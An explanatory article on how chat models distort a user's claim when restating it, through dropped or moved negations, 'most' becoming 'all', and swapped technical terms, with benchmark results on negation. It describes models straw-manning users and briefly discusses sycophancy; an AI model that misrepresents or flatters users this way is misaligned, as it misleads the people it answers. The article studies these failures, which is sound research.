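# How chat models misread negation, vague quantifiers and technical wording when they restate a user's claim

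## What it means for a chat model to restate a claim

A chat model is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers written messages in ordinary language. When it replies to an opinion, it relies on a restatement, which is its own wording of the user's claim. The reply may include this restatement or only assume it. The model may get the claim slightly wrong by dropping a "not", turning "most" into "all", or replacing an everyday word with a technical measure. It may then argue, sometimes with good evidence, against a claim the user never made. Such a distorted claim, refuted in place of the real one, is called a straw man.

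Researchers have rarely measured the whole sequence, from claim to rewording to rebuttal, in live conversations. Most of the evidence covers one part of the sequence and comes from tests of how models read sentences, experiments in which models rewrite text, and transcripts that users have published.

Restating a claim can be useful. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, traces the practice back to Socrates. A listener who can put a point in other words shows that they understood it, and the speaker can correct them if they didn't, which is why people so often ask "Did you mean ...?" Wahle also shows that a small change can ruin a paraphrase. Removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" keeps seven of the eight words but reverses the advice.

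### How a chat model produces a reply

A chat model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, including the user's message, any earlier conversation and whatever part of the reply already exists. It picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. No separate component stores the user's claim and protects it from change. The claim stays in the text and influences each new token, but so do the rest of the text and the patterns learned in training, which are stored in the model's weights (its adjustable numbers).

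Those habits come from two stages of training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) outlines. During pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, mostly text for a chat model, and adjust its weights when its predictions are wrong. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. Post-training then turns it, in the words of Claude's developer, Anthropic, "from a predictive text model into an AI assistant".

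In post-training, developers show the model examples of good replies, then have it produce its own and reward the better ones. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, bases the reward on human raters' preferences, but AI models can now do the rating instead. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only people could once give good enough feedback, and that far cheaper data from AI models has since become widespread.

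*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two kinds of reward in the model's last round of training. Fixed rules scored mathematics, code and logic, while learned reward models, which are programs that estimate how good a reply is, scored more general material. Restating a user's opinion belongs with the general material, since no fixed rule can determine whether the restatement is fair.

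### Where restatements occur

The easiest restatements to spot are the explicit ones, which begin with something like "you're saying that ...". They are nearly universal in conversations about feelings. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, had six models answer Reddit posts from people seeking support, and looked for paraphrases such as "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed". Between 95 and 100 percent of each model's replies contained at least one. Writers with a background in psychology also paraphrased in 91 percent of their replies to the same kind of post. The models are now old, the topic was emotional support rather than argument, and the study counted whether a reply paraphrased the poster, not how well. Still, a model that paraphrases this often has many chances to get the user's meaning wrong.

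Other restatements appear inside a rebuttal. When a reply opens with "While it's tempting to think talent is everything, practice matters too," the first clause restates the user's view without attributing it to them. A user who wrote that talent matters more than people admit could easily miss the restatement.

Many recent models, called reasoning models, write out a chain of thought (working text) before the visible answer, and they often restate the user's message there too. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, DeepSeek-R1's chains open with a "problem definition" step, in which the model reformulates the task and typically ends with a sentence such as "I need to find ...". *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) lists "problem restatement" among the recurring kinds of sentence in the chains of a smaller model related to DeepSeek-R1.

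This early restating can be careful. In one problem from the DeepSeek study, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and "half that much" white. The model copies out the question, decides that "that much" refers to the blue, and later checks whether the phrase could refer to anything else. The study analysed 400 reasoning chains, on tasks that ranged from arithmetic to grammatically confusing sentences. None of the tasks involved a dispute with a user over an opinion, so the study shows that the restating step exists but not how well it handles opinions.

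The hardest restatements to catch never appear in words at all. Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, give a formal account of them under the name "intent hallucination". They break a user's query *q* into a set of separate requirements, *C(q)*. Ideally the model's reply depends on exactly those requirements:

P(reply | *q*) = P(reply | *C(q)*)

The model often replies as if the request had an altered set of requirements, *Ĉ(q)*, with one requirement dropped, changed or added. For example, a model asked to summarise an article it was not given may produce a summary anyway. The reply fits a request the user did not make, so it counts as an error under this definition even if its contents are accurate.

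Nobody can observe *Ĉ(q)* directly, so Hao and colleagues infer the mismatch by listing the requirements in the query and checking the reply against each. Their queries are instructions, but the same inference works for opinions if the reader considers which claim the objections in the reply would refute. For example, a user might write that rent control can work in small towns and get a reply that consists entirely of evidence that it failed in large cities. That evidence would count against "rent control works everywhere", so that is the claim the model answered.

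Users sometimes point out a misreading themselves. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), a study of misunderstandings between people and models, uses the term "repair" for a message that directly corrects the other side, such as "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python". A repair is good evidence that something went wrong, but many people move on without correcting a misunderstanding, so the absence of a repair is only weak evidence that nothing did.

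### The situation test

A reader can judge whether a restatement is faithful to the original claim without knowing whether either is true. A claim *allows* a situation if the claim would be true in it, and *rules out* every other situation. To compare the two claims, the reader can describe a situation that the original allows and check whether the restatement allows it too, then repeat the test starting from the restatement.

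*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) applies this idea to edited scientific prose. If a passage reports "roughly" 1.5 percent water and an edit changes "roughly" to "exactly", a true value of 1.49 percent is consistent with the original but makes the edited version false. This comparison doesn't require measuring the actual water content.

A constructed set of restatements of "The bus is often late" shows the possible results.

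| Restatement | Situation only the original allows | Situation only the restatement allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bus frequently runs late" | none | none | faithful |
| "The bus is always late" | late three days in five | none | stronger |
| "The bus has been late at least once" | none | late once in ten years | weaker |
| "The bus is never late" | late three days in five | on time every day | contradictory: no situation fits both |
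| "The bus is often crowded" | late three days in five, half empty | on time every day, packed | a different claim: some situations fit both |

If even one situation would make the original claim true and the restatement false, or the reverse, the meaning has changed. Failing to find such a situation is less conclusive, because the right one may not have come to mind.

Strengthening a claim makes it easier to attack. If a user says the bus is "often late" and the model restates this as "always late", one punctual morning refutes the restatement but not the original claim. Kaliutau points out that a stronger claim needs more evidence even if it happens to be true, so the user now has to defend more than they said. If the model instead weakens the claim, it can agree that the bus has been late at least once and leave the user's actual complaint unanswered.

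Logicians have an equivalent definition. *φ₁* and *φ₂* stand for two claims, *B* for shared background knowledge, and ⊨ for "guarantees the truth of". *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (2009) counts the claims as paraphrases when both of these hold:

(*φ₁* and *B*) ⊨ *φ₂*

(*φ₂* and *B*) ⊨ *φ₁*

The *B* matters in conversation. Wahle's example is "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick". The sentences convey the same thing to friends who know that the speaker's only dog is a chihuahua. But someone who dislikes chihuahuas may not dislike dogs in general. The situations in the test should therefore fit what both sides already take for granted.

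Applied strictly, the test rejects some restatements that people would ordinarily accept. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) reports on sentence pairs that human annotators had accepted as paraphrases. Only 64 percent of the pairs held in both directions, meaning that each sentence guaranteed the other. Another 28 percent held in one direction only, and in the remaining 8 percent the annotators found that neither sentence guaranteed the other. One accepted pair equated having a higher chance of getting something with getting it. None of the pairs were contradictory.

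People evidently tolerate a good deal of drift when a model restates their claims, and it often does no harm. An inaccurate restatement becomes a problem when the model's objection depends on the difference between the restatement and the original claim. Users cannot assume that such differences are rare. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) found that none of nine models preserved a stated position more than 70 percent of the time under default settings.

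### A constructed example

Suppose a user writes: "I'm not saying intelligence doesn't matter for success. I'm saying most jobs don't reward it, and some punish it." The model replies: "You claim IQ doesn't predict job performance, but studies show it does."

The reply changes the user's claim in three ways. It attributes to the user a flat denial that intelligence matters, which the user explicitly declined to make. It drops "most jobs" and "some", leaving the claim without limits. It also replaces everyday words with technical ones, so "intelligence" becomes "IQ", and whether jobs reward it becomes whether it predicts "job performance".

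By this test, the restatement is a different claim from the user's, because either could be true while the other is false. Suppose people with high IQ scores do their jobs better, but most employers pay and promote by seniority, and a few hold back anyone who outperforms the boss. The user's claim is then true and the restatement is false. If instead IQ scores had no connection with how well people work, but nearly every employer paid extra to staff who seem clever, the restatement would be true and the user's claim false. Both claims could also be true together, so the restatement does not contradict the original. The studies in the reply may be sound, and the user could accept all of them without giving up anything they wrote.

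### Factual error, flattery and requests for precision

Researchers use "hallucination" for model output that is false or that departs from what the user supplied, and several surveys separate the two. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into failures of factuality, which conflict with knowledge about the world, and failures of faithfulness, which conflict with the prompt or earlier text. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) makes much the same distinction and adds that a reply can be correct and still fail to address what the user asked.

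A bad restatement is unfaithful to what the user said. The false part of the reply about IQ is "You claim", and a reader can detect it only by checking the user's message. Kennedy's *Another Field Note from an AI Fail* (2026) includes a transcript in which the model describes its fault as "loss of fidelity" rather than factual error, though a model's account of its own failings is weak evidence about their cause.

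Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, usually moves a reply towards the user's view. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines it as fitting in too much with what the user seems to want or believe, even when this impairs good judgement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user expresses a belief, preference or view of themselves; the reply moves towards it; and the model's judgement becomes less independent as a result. The IQ reply meets the first condition but not the second, because it moves away from the user's view.

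A model can misstate a claim and flatter the user at the same time. If someone writes that their essay has a few good lines and the model agrees that the essay is brilliant, the model has both strengthened the claim and flattered the writer. Flattery is a fault in how a model responds to a claim, so making a model less agreeable would not by itself stop it from responding to a claim the user didn't make.

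Asking for precision is different again, and often useful. "Intelligence" is a loose word, and a model can leave the choice of meaning to the user by asking "Do you mean IQ scores, or something broader?" or by answering conditionally, as in "If you mean IQ, the research points the other way." The model errs when it chooses a meaning without saying so and then treats it as what the user meant. Some interpretation is unavoidable, as developers recognise. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, says that requests should be "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally" and that the model should look for the most plausible reading.

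A model that asks a clarifying question may still misuse the answer, and being asked may make users less likely to notice. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before it replied. Some replies broke a stated requirement of the task. Participants who had been asked questions felt better understood, but spent less time reviewing the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept a fault if it concerned something the questions had covered. These were shopping and travel tasks, and nobody has shown the same effect in an argument. But a user who has just explained what they meant by "intelligence" has an obvious reason to stop checking which meaning the reply uses.

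## Negation: when "not" is dropped, moved or reversed

In the example about intelligence, the user wrote "I'm not saying intelligence doesn't matter", but the model rebutted the claim that intelligence doesn't matter. Dropping a "not" can turn a claim into its opposite. A "not" can also stay in the restatement but attach to a different part of the sentence, making the restatement look closer to the original than it is.

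The constructed examples below show six ways this can happen. The last column gives a situation where the user's sentence is true and the restatement is false.

| Error | What the user wrote | Faulty restatement | Situation that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not all" becomes "none" | "Not all landlords are greedy" | "No landlords are greedy" | Half of them are greedy |
| No opinion becomes a negative opinion | "I don't think the new road will cut traffic. I haven't seen any figures" | "You think the road won't cut traffic" | The user is undecided |
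| A view the user disowns becomes the user's view | "I'm not saying the mayor took bribes" | "You say the mayor took bribes" | The user accuses nobody |
| A double negation loses one half | "It's not impossible that the school will close" | "You say the school can't close" | There is a small chance of closure |
| Denying a negative becomes asserting a positive | "I'm not unhappy with my job" | "You're happy with your job" | The job is tolerable |
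| "Not" leaves its clause | "The nurses who did not strike kept their bonus" | "The nurses who struck did not keep their bonus" | Every nurse kept it |

Some of these restatements would be right in other conversations. People who say "I don't think it will rain" usually mean that they think it will stay dry, which linguists call neg-raising. In the table, only the remark about missing figures shows that the user is undecided. "I'm not unhappy" can be a modest way of saying that things are going very well. "I'm not saying the mayor took bribes" can be an insinuation, but even then "You say the mayor took bribes" is a poor restatement because it treats a hint as an accusation. A model therefore needs the rest of the message to interpret these phrases, and sometimes the meaning will still be unclear.

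### Scope

*Negation in Cognitive Reasoning* (2020) distinguishes the cue of a negation from its scope. The cue is the word or part of a word that signals the negation, such as "never", the "un-" in "unfair", or a verb with a negative meaning like "deny". The scope is the part of the sentence that the cue affects. A faithful restatement can use a different cue but must keep the same scope.

With ¬ for "it is not true that", the first two errors in the table look like this:

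| What the user wrote | Restatement |
|---|---|
| ¬ (all landlords are greedy) | all landlords are (¬ greedy) |
| ¬ (I think the road will cut traffic) | I think ¬ (the road will cut traffic) |

In both restatements the "not" has moved past a word ("all" or "think") and now applies to less of the sentence, which makes the claim stronger. If no landlords are greedy, then not all of them are, but the reverse doesn't follow.

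The same thing can happen with "and". So, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Thunder-NUBench*, a test of how well models understand negation, give the logical rule:

Neg(*P* and *Q*) ≡ Neg(*P*) or Neg(*Q*)

A user who denies that a plan is both cheap and safe is saying that it lacks at least one of these qualities. If a model restates this as "You say the plan is neither cheap nor safe", it changes "at least one" to "both", so the user now has to defend two criticisms.

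English doesn't always make clear which part of a sentence "not" applies to. "He didn't resign because of the scandal" may mean that he stayed, or that he left for some other reason. *Negation in Cognitive Reasoning* has the example "They didn't release the UFO files until 2008." The negation cue is "n't", yet most readers will conclude that the files did come out. A restatement that stopped after "files" would keep the first six words but get the main event wrong.

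Negations inside subordinate clauses are common, at least in Korean. Jung, So and colleagues (2026), in *Thunder-KoNUBench*, searched 29,476 Korean sentences and found 3,160 with a grammatical negation. Only a third of those negations were in the main clause. Almost as many were in clauses that describe a noun, like "who did not strike" in the table. A model that notices a "not" but loses track of which clause it belongs to could misread many of these sentences.

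### Contradictory and contrary claims

Two claims are contradictory if exactly one of them must be true, as with "The lamp is on" and "The lamp is not on". They are contrary if they cannot both be true but can both be false. An example from So and colleagues is the claim that a person was born in France and the claim that the same person was born in Italy. Both are false if the person was born in Chile.

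Researchers who study language models often call both kinds "contradictions", as people do in everyday speech. "The bus is often late" and "The bus is never late" are contradictory in this loose sense because they can't both be true. Strictly, they are contraries, because both are false if the bus is late once a year.

Denying one of two contradictory claims commits a speaker to the other, so a person who says "The patient isn't dead" has said that the patient is alive. This isn't true of contraries such as "happy" and "unhappy". A person can be neither, so "not unhappy" doesn't guarantee "happy". Many words for opinions work the same way, including "support" and "oppose". A user who writes "I'm not against nuclear power" hasn't necessarily expressed support for it, and a model that replies with a list of its drawbacks may be responding to a view the user doesn't hold.

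"Should" is especially easy to get wrong. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, point out that "They should do it" and "They should not do it" are contraries. Both are false if the action is permissible but not required. So a user who rejects "She should not report her colleague" may think only that reporting is one acceptable choice.

Even specialists can mix up these relations. So and colleagues used a model to draft incompatible sentences for their test, and their prompt offers "All people are dying" and "Some people are dying" as an example. These two are neither contradictory nor contrary, because if all people are dying then some people are. (The researchers reviewed the drafts by hand afterwards.)

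### The negations in the intelligence example

The user's first sentence was "I'm not saying intelligence doesn't matter for success." It contains two cues. The one in "doesn't" applies only to "matter", while the one in "I'm not saying" applies to everything after it. If *M* stands for "intelligence matters for success", the sentence has this structure:

¬ (I say that ¬*M*)

The model's version, "You claim IQ doesn't predict job performance", drops the outer negation. Its structure is "I say that ¬*M*", with new technical terms in place of *M*.

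Cancelling the two negations would also be a mistake. They cancel in "It's not true that intelligence doesn't matter", but in the user's sentence the first negation applies to "saying". The user is declining to claim that intelligence doesn't matter, not claiming that it does, although most readers would guess that they think it matters to some degree. "You aren't denying that intelligence matters" is a safer restatement than "You say intelligence matters".

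The next sentence, "most jobs don't reward it", contains a third negation, which may be the source of the "doesn't" in the reply. The model could have ignored the first sentence and turned "don't reward it" into "doesn't predict job performance". The reply is consistent with both explanations.

### Comparing sentences

Early language models largely ignored negation. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. In simple sentences such as "A robin is a ...", BERT always rated the true ending as more likely than the false one, but it never did so when the sentence was negated, as in "A robin is not a ...". *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2023) found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on negated prompts. In another test from that period, which García-Ferrero and colleagues built from about 400,000 sentences,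 models relied on superficial cues and extra training only partly helped, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026).

More recent models do much better when they only have to decide how two sentences relate. Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Negation*, gave models a short text followed by a statement and asked whether the statement followed from the text. They then asked again with the statement's main verb negated. A model that takes account of the "not" should change its answer. The largest Llama model they tested, with 70 billion parameters, gave opposite answers for between 79 and 95 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did so for only 38 to 65 percent, so size now seems to help, contrary to the earlier finding.

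In a related test in Brazilian Portuguese, *NegNLI-BR* (Westhelle and Moreira, 2026) examined whether models could distinguish negations that change what a sentence implies from those that don't. Many recent open models could, including some small ones.

*Thunder-NUBench* is a harder test because all the wrong answers are plausible. It has 1,261 English sentences, most of them from Wikipedia summaries and a fact-checking dataset. For each one, the model has to find the "standard negation", which reverses the truth of the whole sentence, among four options. One of the sentences states that chromosome 2 is the second-largest human chromosome and gives its length and its share of human DNA. The options are:

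- the standard negation, on which chromosome 2 isn't the second-largest;
- a local negation, on which it is the second-largest but doesn't have the stated length or share of DNA;
- a contradiction, on which it is the smallest;
- a paraphrase, which repeats the original claim in different words.

So and colleagues tried two sets of instructions. One defined standard negation briefly, and the other explained step by step how to construct it. These are the percentages of correct answers from commercial models that had seen no worked examples:

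| Model | Brief definition | Step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 71.3 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.7 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.1 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.2 | 86.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.6 | 91.5 |

Eleven people who answered 50 of the questions with the step-by-step instructions averaged 78 percent, with individual scores ranging from 58 to 96. All of these models are now old, and the best of them already beat the average person. Outright failure to recognise which sentence reverses another is therefore now fairly rare in capable models, provided they know this is the task.

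The human scores also suggest that the test measures something besides ordinary understanding. Its definition of negation comes from formal logic, where the negation of "If *P*, then *Q*" is "*P* and not *Q*". Under that rule, denying that firms will leave if taxes rise means saying that taxes will rise and firms will stay. Most people would mean only that firms might stay if taxes rise. A model could learn the rule perfectly and still restate such claims badly.

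The weaker Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, chose wrongly on 46 percent of questions with the brief definition. In 71 percent of those errors it picked the local negation, a sentence that contains a "not" but with the wrong scope. It did worst on sentences with two main clauses, where more than half the time it chose the option that negated only one of them.

The Korean test by Jung and colleagues has the same four kinds of option. They ran it on 47 models, 18 of them Korean. Ten people averaged 97.6 percent on a sample of 50 questions, so people had little trouble with this test. The 35 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters averaged about 59 percent when they picked a lettered answer, and about 51 percent when the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to each sentence as a continuation. Scores generally rose with model size, though the rise slowed or reversed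 between 8 and 12 billion parameters.

Jung and colleagues also negated the questions in an existing Korean test in which models read a passage and answer true or false. Average accuracy fell from 67.2 to 53.7 percent, not far above chance. Most of the models were small and open, so these averages are weak evidence of how the best commercial models would perform.

### Questions with a familiar answer

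Models have much more trouble with "not" when it conflicts with a strong learned association. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, gave models a passage about Jimi Hendrix and asked who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967. Mistral 7B correctly answered "Jimi Hendrix". It gave the same answer when asked who did *not* set fire to his guitar.

Kim and colleagues call this "negation blindness", and count it only if the model got the original question right. Otherwise an error might come from ignorance and have nothing to do with negation. Their score is

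BLD = |*V*pos ∩ *V*neg| / |*Q*|

where *Q* is the set of all questions, *V*pos contains those the model answered correctly in their original form, and *V*neg contains those for which it gave the same answer to the negated form. The score is the share of questions that belong to both groups.

Four models answered trivia questions in four formats. When they answered in their own words, scores ranged from 26 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 43 percent for GPT-3.5. With multiple choice, scores ranged from 34 to 68 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-3.5 are old, and the other two models are small. Larger models in the Llama family did better in every format.

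Longer reasoning also helped. Training Qwen2.5 7B to reason at length before answering cut its score from 47 to 17 percent, but slightly lowered its accuracy on the original questions. Telling a model to think step by step had less consistent effects, and made GPT-3.5 worse on yes-or-no questions.

Newer models still have this problem. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues built 105,048 examples from six existing tests covering factual knowledge, logical reasoning and questions about images. They negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", typically turning a question like "What is the capital of Spain?" into "What is not the capital of Spain?" Like Kim and colleagues, they looked only at cases in which the model had answered the original question correctly.

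GPT-5.6 Luna then repeated that answer to the negated question in 52 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40 percent. Both are recent commercial models, though not the strongest their developers offer. Across all eight models, the rate ranged from 37 to 71 percent. When a model did change its answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a helpful reader might take the question for a typo, which could explain some of the repeated answers. It doesn't obviously explain why models repeated an answer more often the more confident they had been in it. Kim and colleagues similarly found that negation blindness was worse for questions about well-known people and things.

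Yoon and colleagues also looked inside four of the open models, using examples in which the model had handled the "not" successfully. In their main example, Gemma 3 12B, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The "not" first affects the model's internal representation of the words that say what kind of answer is wanted, such as "the capital of".
2. From there its effect reaches the end of the prompt, where the answer takes shape. It shifts the representation there in a similar direction whatever the question is about. When the researchers subtracted this shift, the model went back to its original answer in up to 49 percent of cases.
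3. Components that retrieve "Madrid" become less active, while others that favour city names in general become more active.
4. A further set of components promotes a favourite alternative, such as "Paris".

On this account, the "not" makes the model less likely to answer "Madrid", but the model still gives that answer if its knowledge of Spain has a stronger effect in the other direction. Psychological research suggests that people instead work out that the answer is Madrid and then exclude it. The alternative that the model favours most can also be the answer it should avoid.

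*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports a compatible result. Most models in that study were nearly perfect on affirmative prompts and much worse on negated ones. Adding "not" consistently shifted the probabilities of the two possible answers, but often too little to change which answer was more likely. Barreto and Jana report in *This is not a Disimprovement* that prompts that warn about negation can improve overall accuracy by up to 3.17 percent.

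None of these experiments asked a model to restate anything. If restating works in a similar way, a model would be most likely to misread a user's "not" when the claim without it is very familiar. For example, it would misread "I'm not saying money can't buy happiness" more often than "I'm not saying gravel can't improve drainage". This is a conjecture, but a researcher could easily test it.

### Moral proposals with and without "not"

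In a test closer to the subject of opinions, Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, each followed by a proposal, and recorded whether the models agreed with it. In one dilemma, a repairman who can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Some prompts proposed that he should rob the store, and others that he should not. A model that judges the robbery consistently should agree with one proposal and disagree with the other. The models were judging proposals, so the results don't show whether they would follow an instruction containing "not".

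The researchers summarise a model's consistency in a Negation Sensitivity Index (NSI). They count a response as endorsing the action if the model agrees that the person should do it or disagrees that the person should not. *P*(*f*) is the share of such responses under phrasing *f*, and the index is the gap between the highest and the lowest share:

NSI = max *P*(*f*) − min *P*(*f*)

Scores range from 0, for a model whose verdict never depends on the phrasing, to 1, for a model that reverses itself completely. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest scores, both about 0.18. GPT-5.2 scored 0.37, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. A version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering scored 0.20, compared with 0.47 for the version that doesn't.

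These scores cover four phrasings, and two of them change more than a "not". One proposes that the repairman should save his daughter "even if it means he must rob the store", which adds a goal and a condition. A high score is therefore evidence of sensitivity to phrasing in general. The simple pair, "should" and "should not", gives a cleaner picture:

| Group | Endorsed the action after "should" | Endorsed the action after "should not" |
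|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The small models rejected about three quarters of all proposals, whether or not they contained a "not", which explains the apparent change of view on robbery in the first row. They agreed with the affirmative proposals 24 percent of the time and with the negated ones 23 percent of the time. The 77 percent endorsement rate after "should not" counts each rejection of a negated proposal as an endorsement of the action.

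The commercial models were steadier on average but could still fail on individual dilemmas. In one, about whether a man should commit a robbery, the US models endorsed the robbery in 40 percent of responses when the proposal was that he should commit it, and in 98 percent when the proposal was that he should not.

The 98 percent figure needs careful interpretation because, as the discussion of "should" showed, a person can reject "He should not do it" without believing that he should. Elkins and Chun had two people read 198 responses, and only one response described the action as permissible but not required, so this possibility explains very little of the figure. The readers also found that 39 of the 102 responses counted as endorsements were not really endorsements, and in 25 of those 39 the model's own reasoning was against the action.

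This could happen because the models had to write "agree" or "disagree" before giving their reasons. A model that disagrees with "He should not rob the store" and then explains why robbery is wrong has probably answered as though the "not" weren't there. Such conflicts between verdict and reasoning appeared in 32 percent of the small open models' responses, but in fewer than 5 percent of those from the US commercial models. A rebuttal that opens with "You claim ..." may run the same risk, since the model commits to a version of the claim before writing anything else about it.

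### What multiple-choice tests can and cannot show

A model that picks the standard negation from four options can distinguish a reversed sentence from one with a "not" in the wrong place. This ability is useful for checking a restatement, because a model without it is unlikely to detect when it has moved a user's negation.

Passing *Thunder-NUBench* is weaker evidence that a model will restate claims faithfully. The test supplies a correct sentence, but in conversation the model has to write one. In the test, the model is also told to attend to negation, which a user giving an opinion won't tell it to do. The task is to reverse the meaning of an encyclopedia sentence, whereas a good restatement keeps the meaning of an informal one. The test also leaves out double negation, such as "I'm not saying intelligence doesn't matter".

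Results can also change with the answer format. In the study by Kim and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B repeated its original answer after the question was negated in 68 percent of cases with multiple choice, but in only 34 percent when it answered freely. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse when answering freely. A multiple-choice score could therefore overstate or understate how well a model performs in conversation.

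While building their tests, the teams behind the English and Korean benchmarks found some evidence of how models write negations. So and colleagues wrote the standard and local negations by hand because models asked for a standard negation often negated a subordinate clause instead. Jung and colleagues did the same after finding that models often negated the wrong part of a sentence or changed something else. Neither team reports how often this happened, but these failures are closer to a bad restatement than anything their tests measure. Liu and colleagues studied rewording itself, and the changes they looked for in their study of stance drift included reversals of stance.

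### Negation in training documents

All of these experiments put the negation in the prompt. *Negation Neglect* (2026) examined negation in training data and found that fine-tuning models (training them further) on documents that flagged certain claims as false raised the models' belief in those claims.

A model can drop a negation even if it reads negation well. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on articles saying "It is false that the town of Marlow banned bicycles." Training makes the model more likely to produce the articles' text, including the words "Marlow banned bicycles." When a user later asks about cycling in Marlow, the articles are not in the prompt, so the model must rely on what training left in its weights. If the link between Marlow and the ban is stronger than the link between the ban and the statement that it is false, the model may report the ban as fact.

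Misreading a prompt is a different failure from mislearning a claim in training, because the user's "not" is still in the prompt while the model writes its reply. The model can copy out the sentence and check it, and the user can point to the word and ask for a correction. To tell the two failures apart, a researcher could put one of the articles in the prompt of a model that wasn't trained on it. If that model correctly answers that Marlow has no ban, but the fine-tuned model answers that it does, the fault lies in how the fine-tuned model learned the claim. Rewording a question might avoid that fault, but removing it would take further training or different documents.

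Restating a user's claim depends mainly on reading the prompt, so *Negation Neglect* is not direct evidence that models will misstate what users tell them. The effect it describes might still contribute to such errors. A model whose training data includes hundreds of articles debunking a popular myth may have a stronger association with the myth than with the careful claims that resemble it. When a user makes one of those careful claims, the model could restate and rebut the myth instead.

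## Vague quantifiers: what happens to "some", "most" and bare generalisations

A model can preserve the negation in a user's claim and still change how many cases the claim covers. If a user writes "Some landlords overcharge", the model may argue against "Landlords overcharge" or "All landlords overcharge". Words like "some", "most" and "all" are quantifiers, which indicate how much of one group belongs to another.

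Linguists usually define quantifiers with sets. Let *J* be the set of jobs and *N* the set of things that don't reward intelligence. Then *J* ∩ *N* contains the jobs that don't reward intelligence, and *J* − *N* contains the jobs that do. The definitions below follow those in *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025).

- "Some jobs don't reward intelligence" is true if at least one job doesn't: *J* ∩ *N* ≠ ∅, where ∅ is the empty set.
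- "Most jobs don't reward intelligence" is true if more than half don't: |*J* ∩ *N*| > |*J* − *N*|, where the bars count the members of a set.
- "Every job fails to reward intelligence" is true if *J* lies wholly inside *N*: *J* ⊆ *N*.

"Many" has no such fixed rule, because its threshold depends on the situation. Sixty people would be many in a lift but few in a football stadium.

Suppose a town has exactly 100 jobs. This table shows which claims are true for different counts:

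| Jobs that don't reward intelligence | "Some don't" | "Most don't" | "Every job fails to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false |
| 50 | true | false | false |
| 51 | true | true | false |
| 99 | true | true | false |
| 100 | true | true | true |

One job that rewards intelligence lowers the count from 100 to 99, which makes the "every" claim false but leaves the other two true. Refuting "most" takes 50 such jobs, and refuting "some" takes all 100. So a model that changes "most" to "all" can refute the claim with one counterexample instead of 50. Some models used to judge other models' text approve a similar change, from "often" to "always".

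### What "some" suggests

The last row of the table may look odd, since people rarely say "some jobs don't" when they know that none do. As Cho (2026) explains in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, "some" logically means at least one and possibly all, but listeners usually infer "not all" because they expect that speakers would have said "all" if they could. Linguists call this kind of suggestion an implicature.

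A speaker can take back an implicature without contradiction, as in "Some jobs don't reward it. In fact, none do." The inference also depends on what the speaker knows. A teacher who has marked half the exams and reports that "some students passed" isn't suggesting that anyone failed.

A model can misread "some" by treating its implicature, "not all", as part of the claim. Suppose a user writes "Some jobs punish intelligence" and the model restates this as "Only some jobs punish intelligence". If research then shows that all jobs do, it refutes the restatement but supports the user's claim.

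Ignoring the implicature of "some" can be just as bad. An author who writes "Some of the reviewers read my paper" is probably complaining that others didn't. "At least one reviewer read your paper" is logically equivalent but loses the complaint. The safest restatement keeps the word "some" and so preserves that suggestion.

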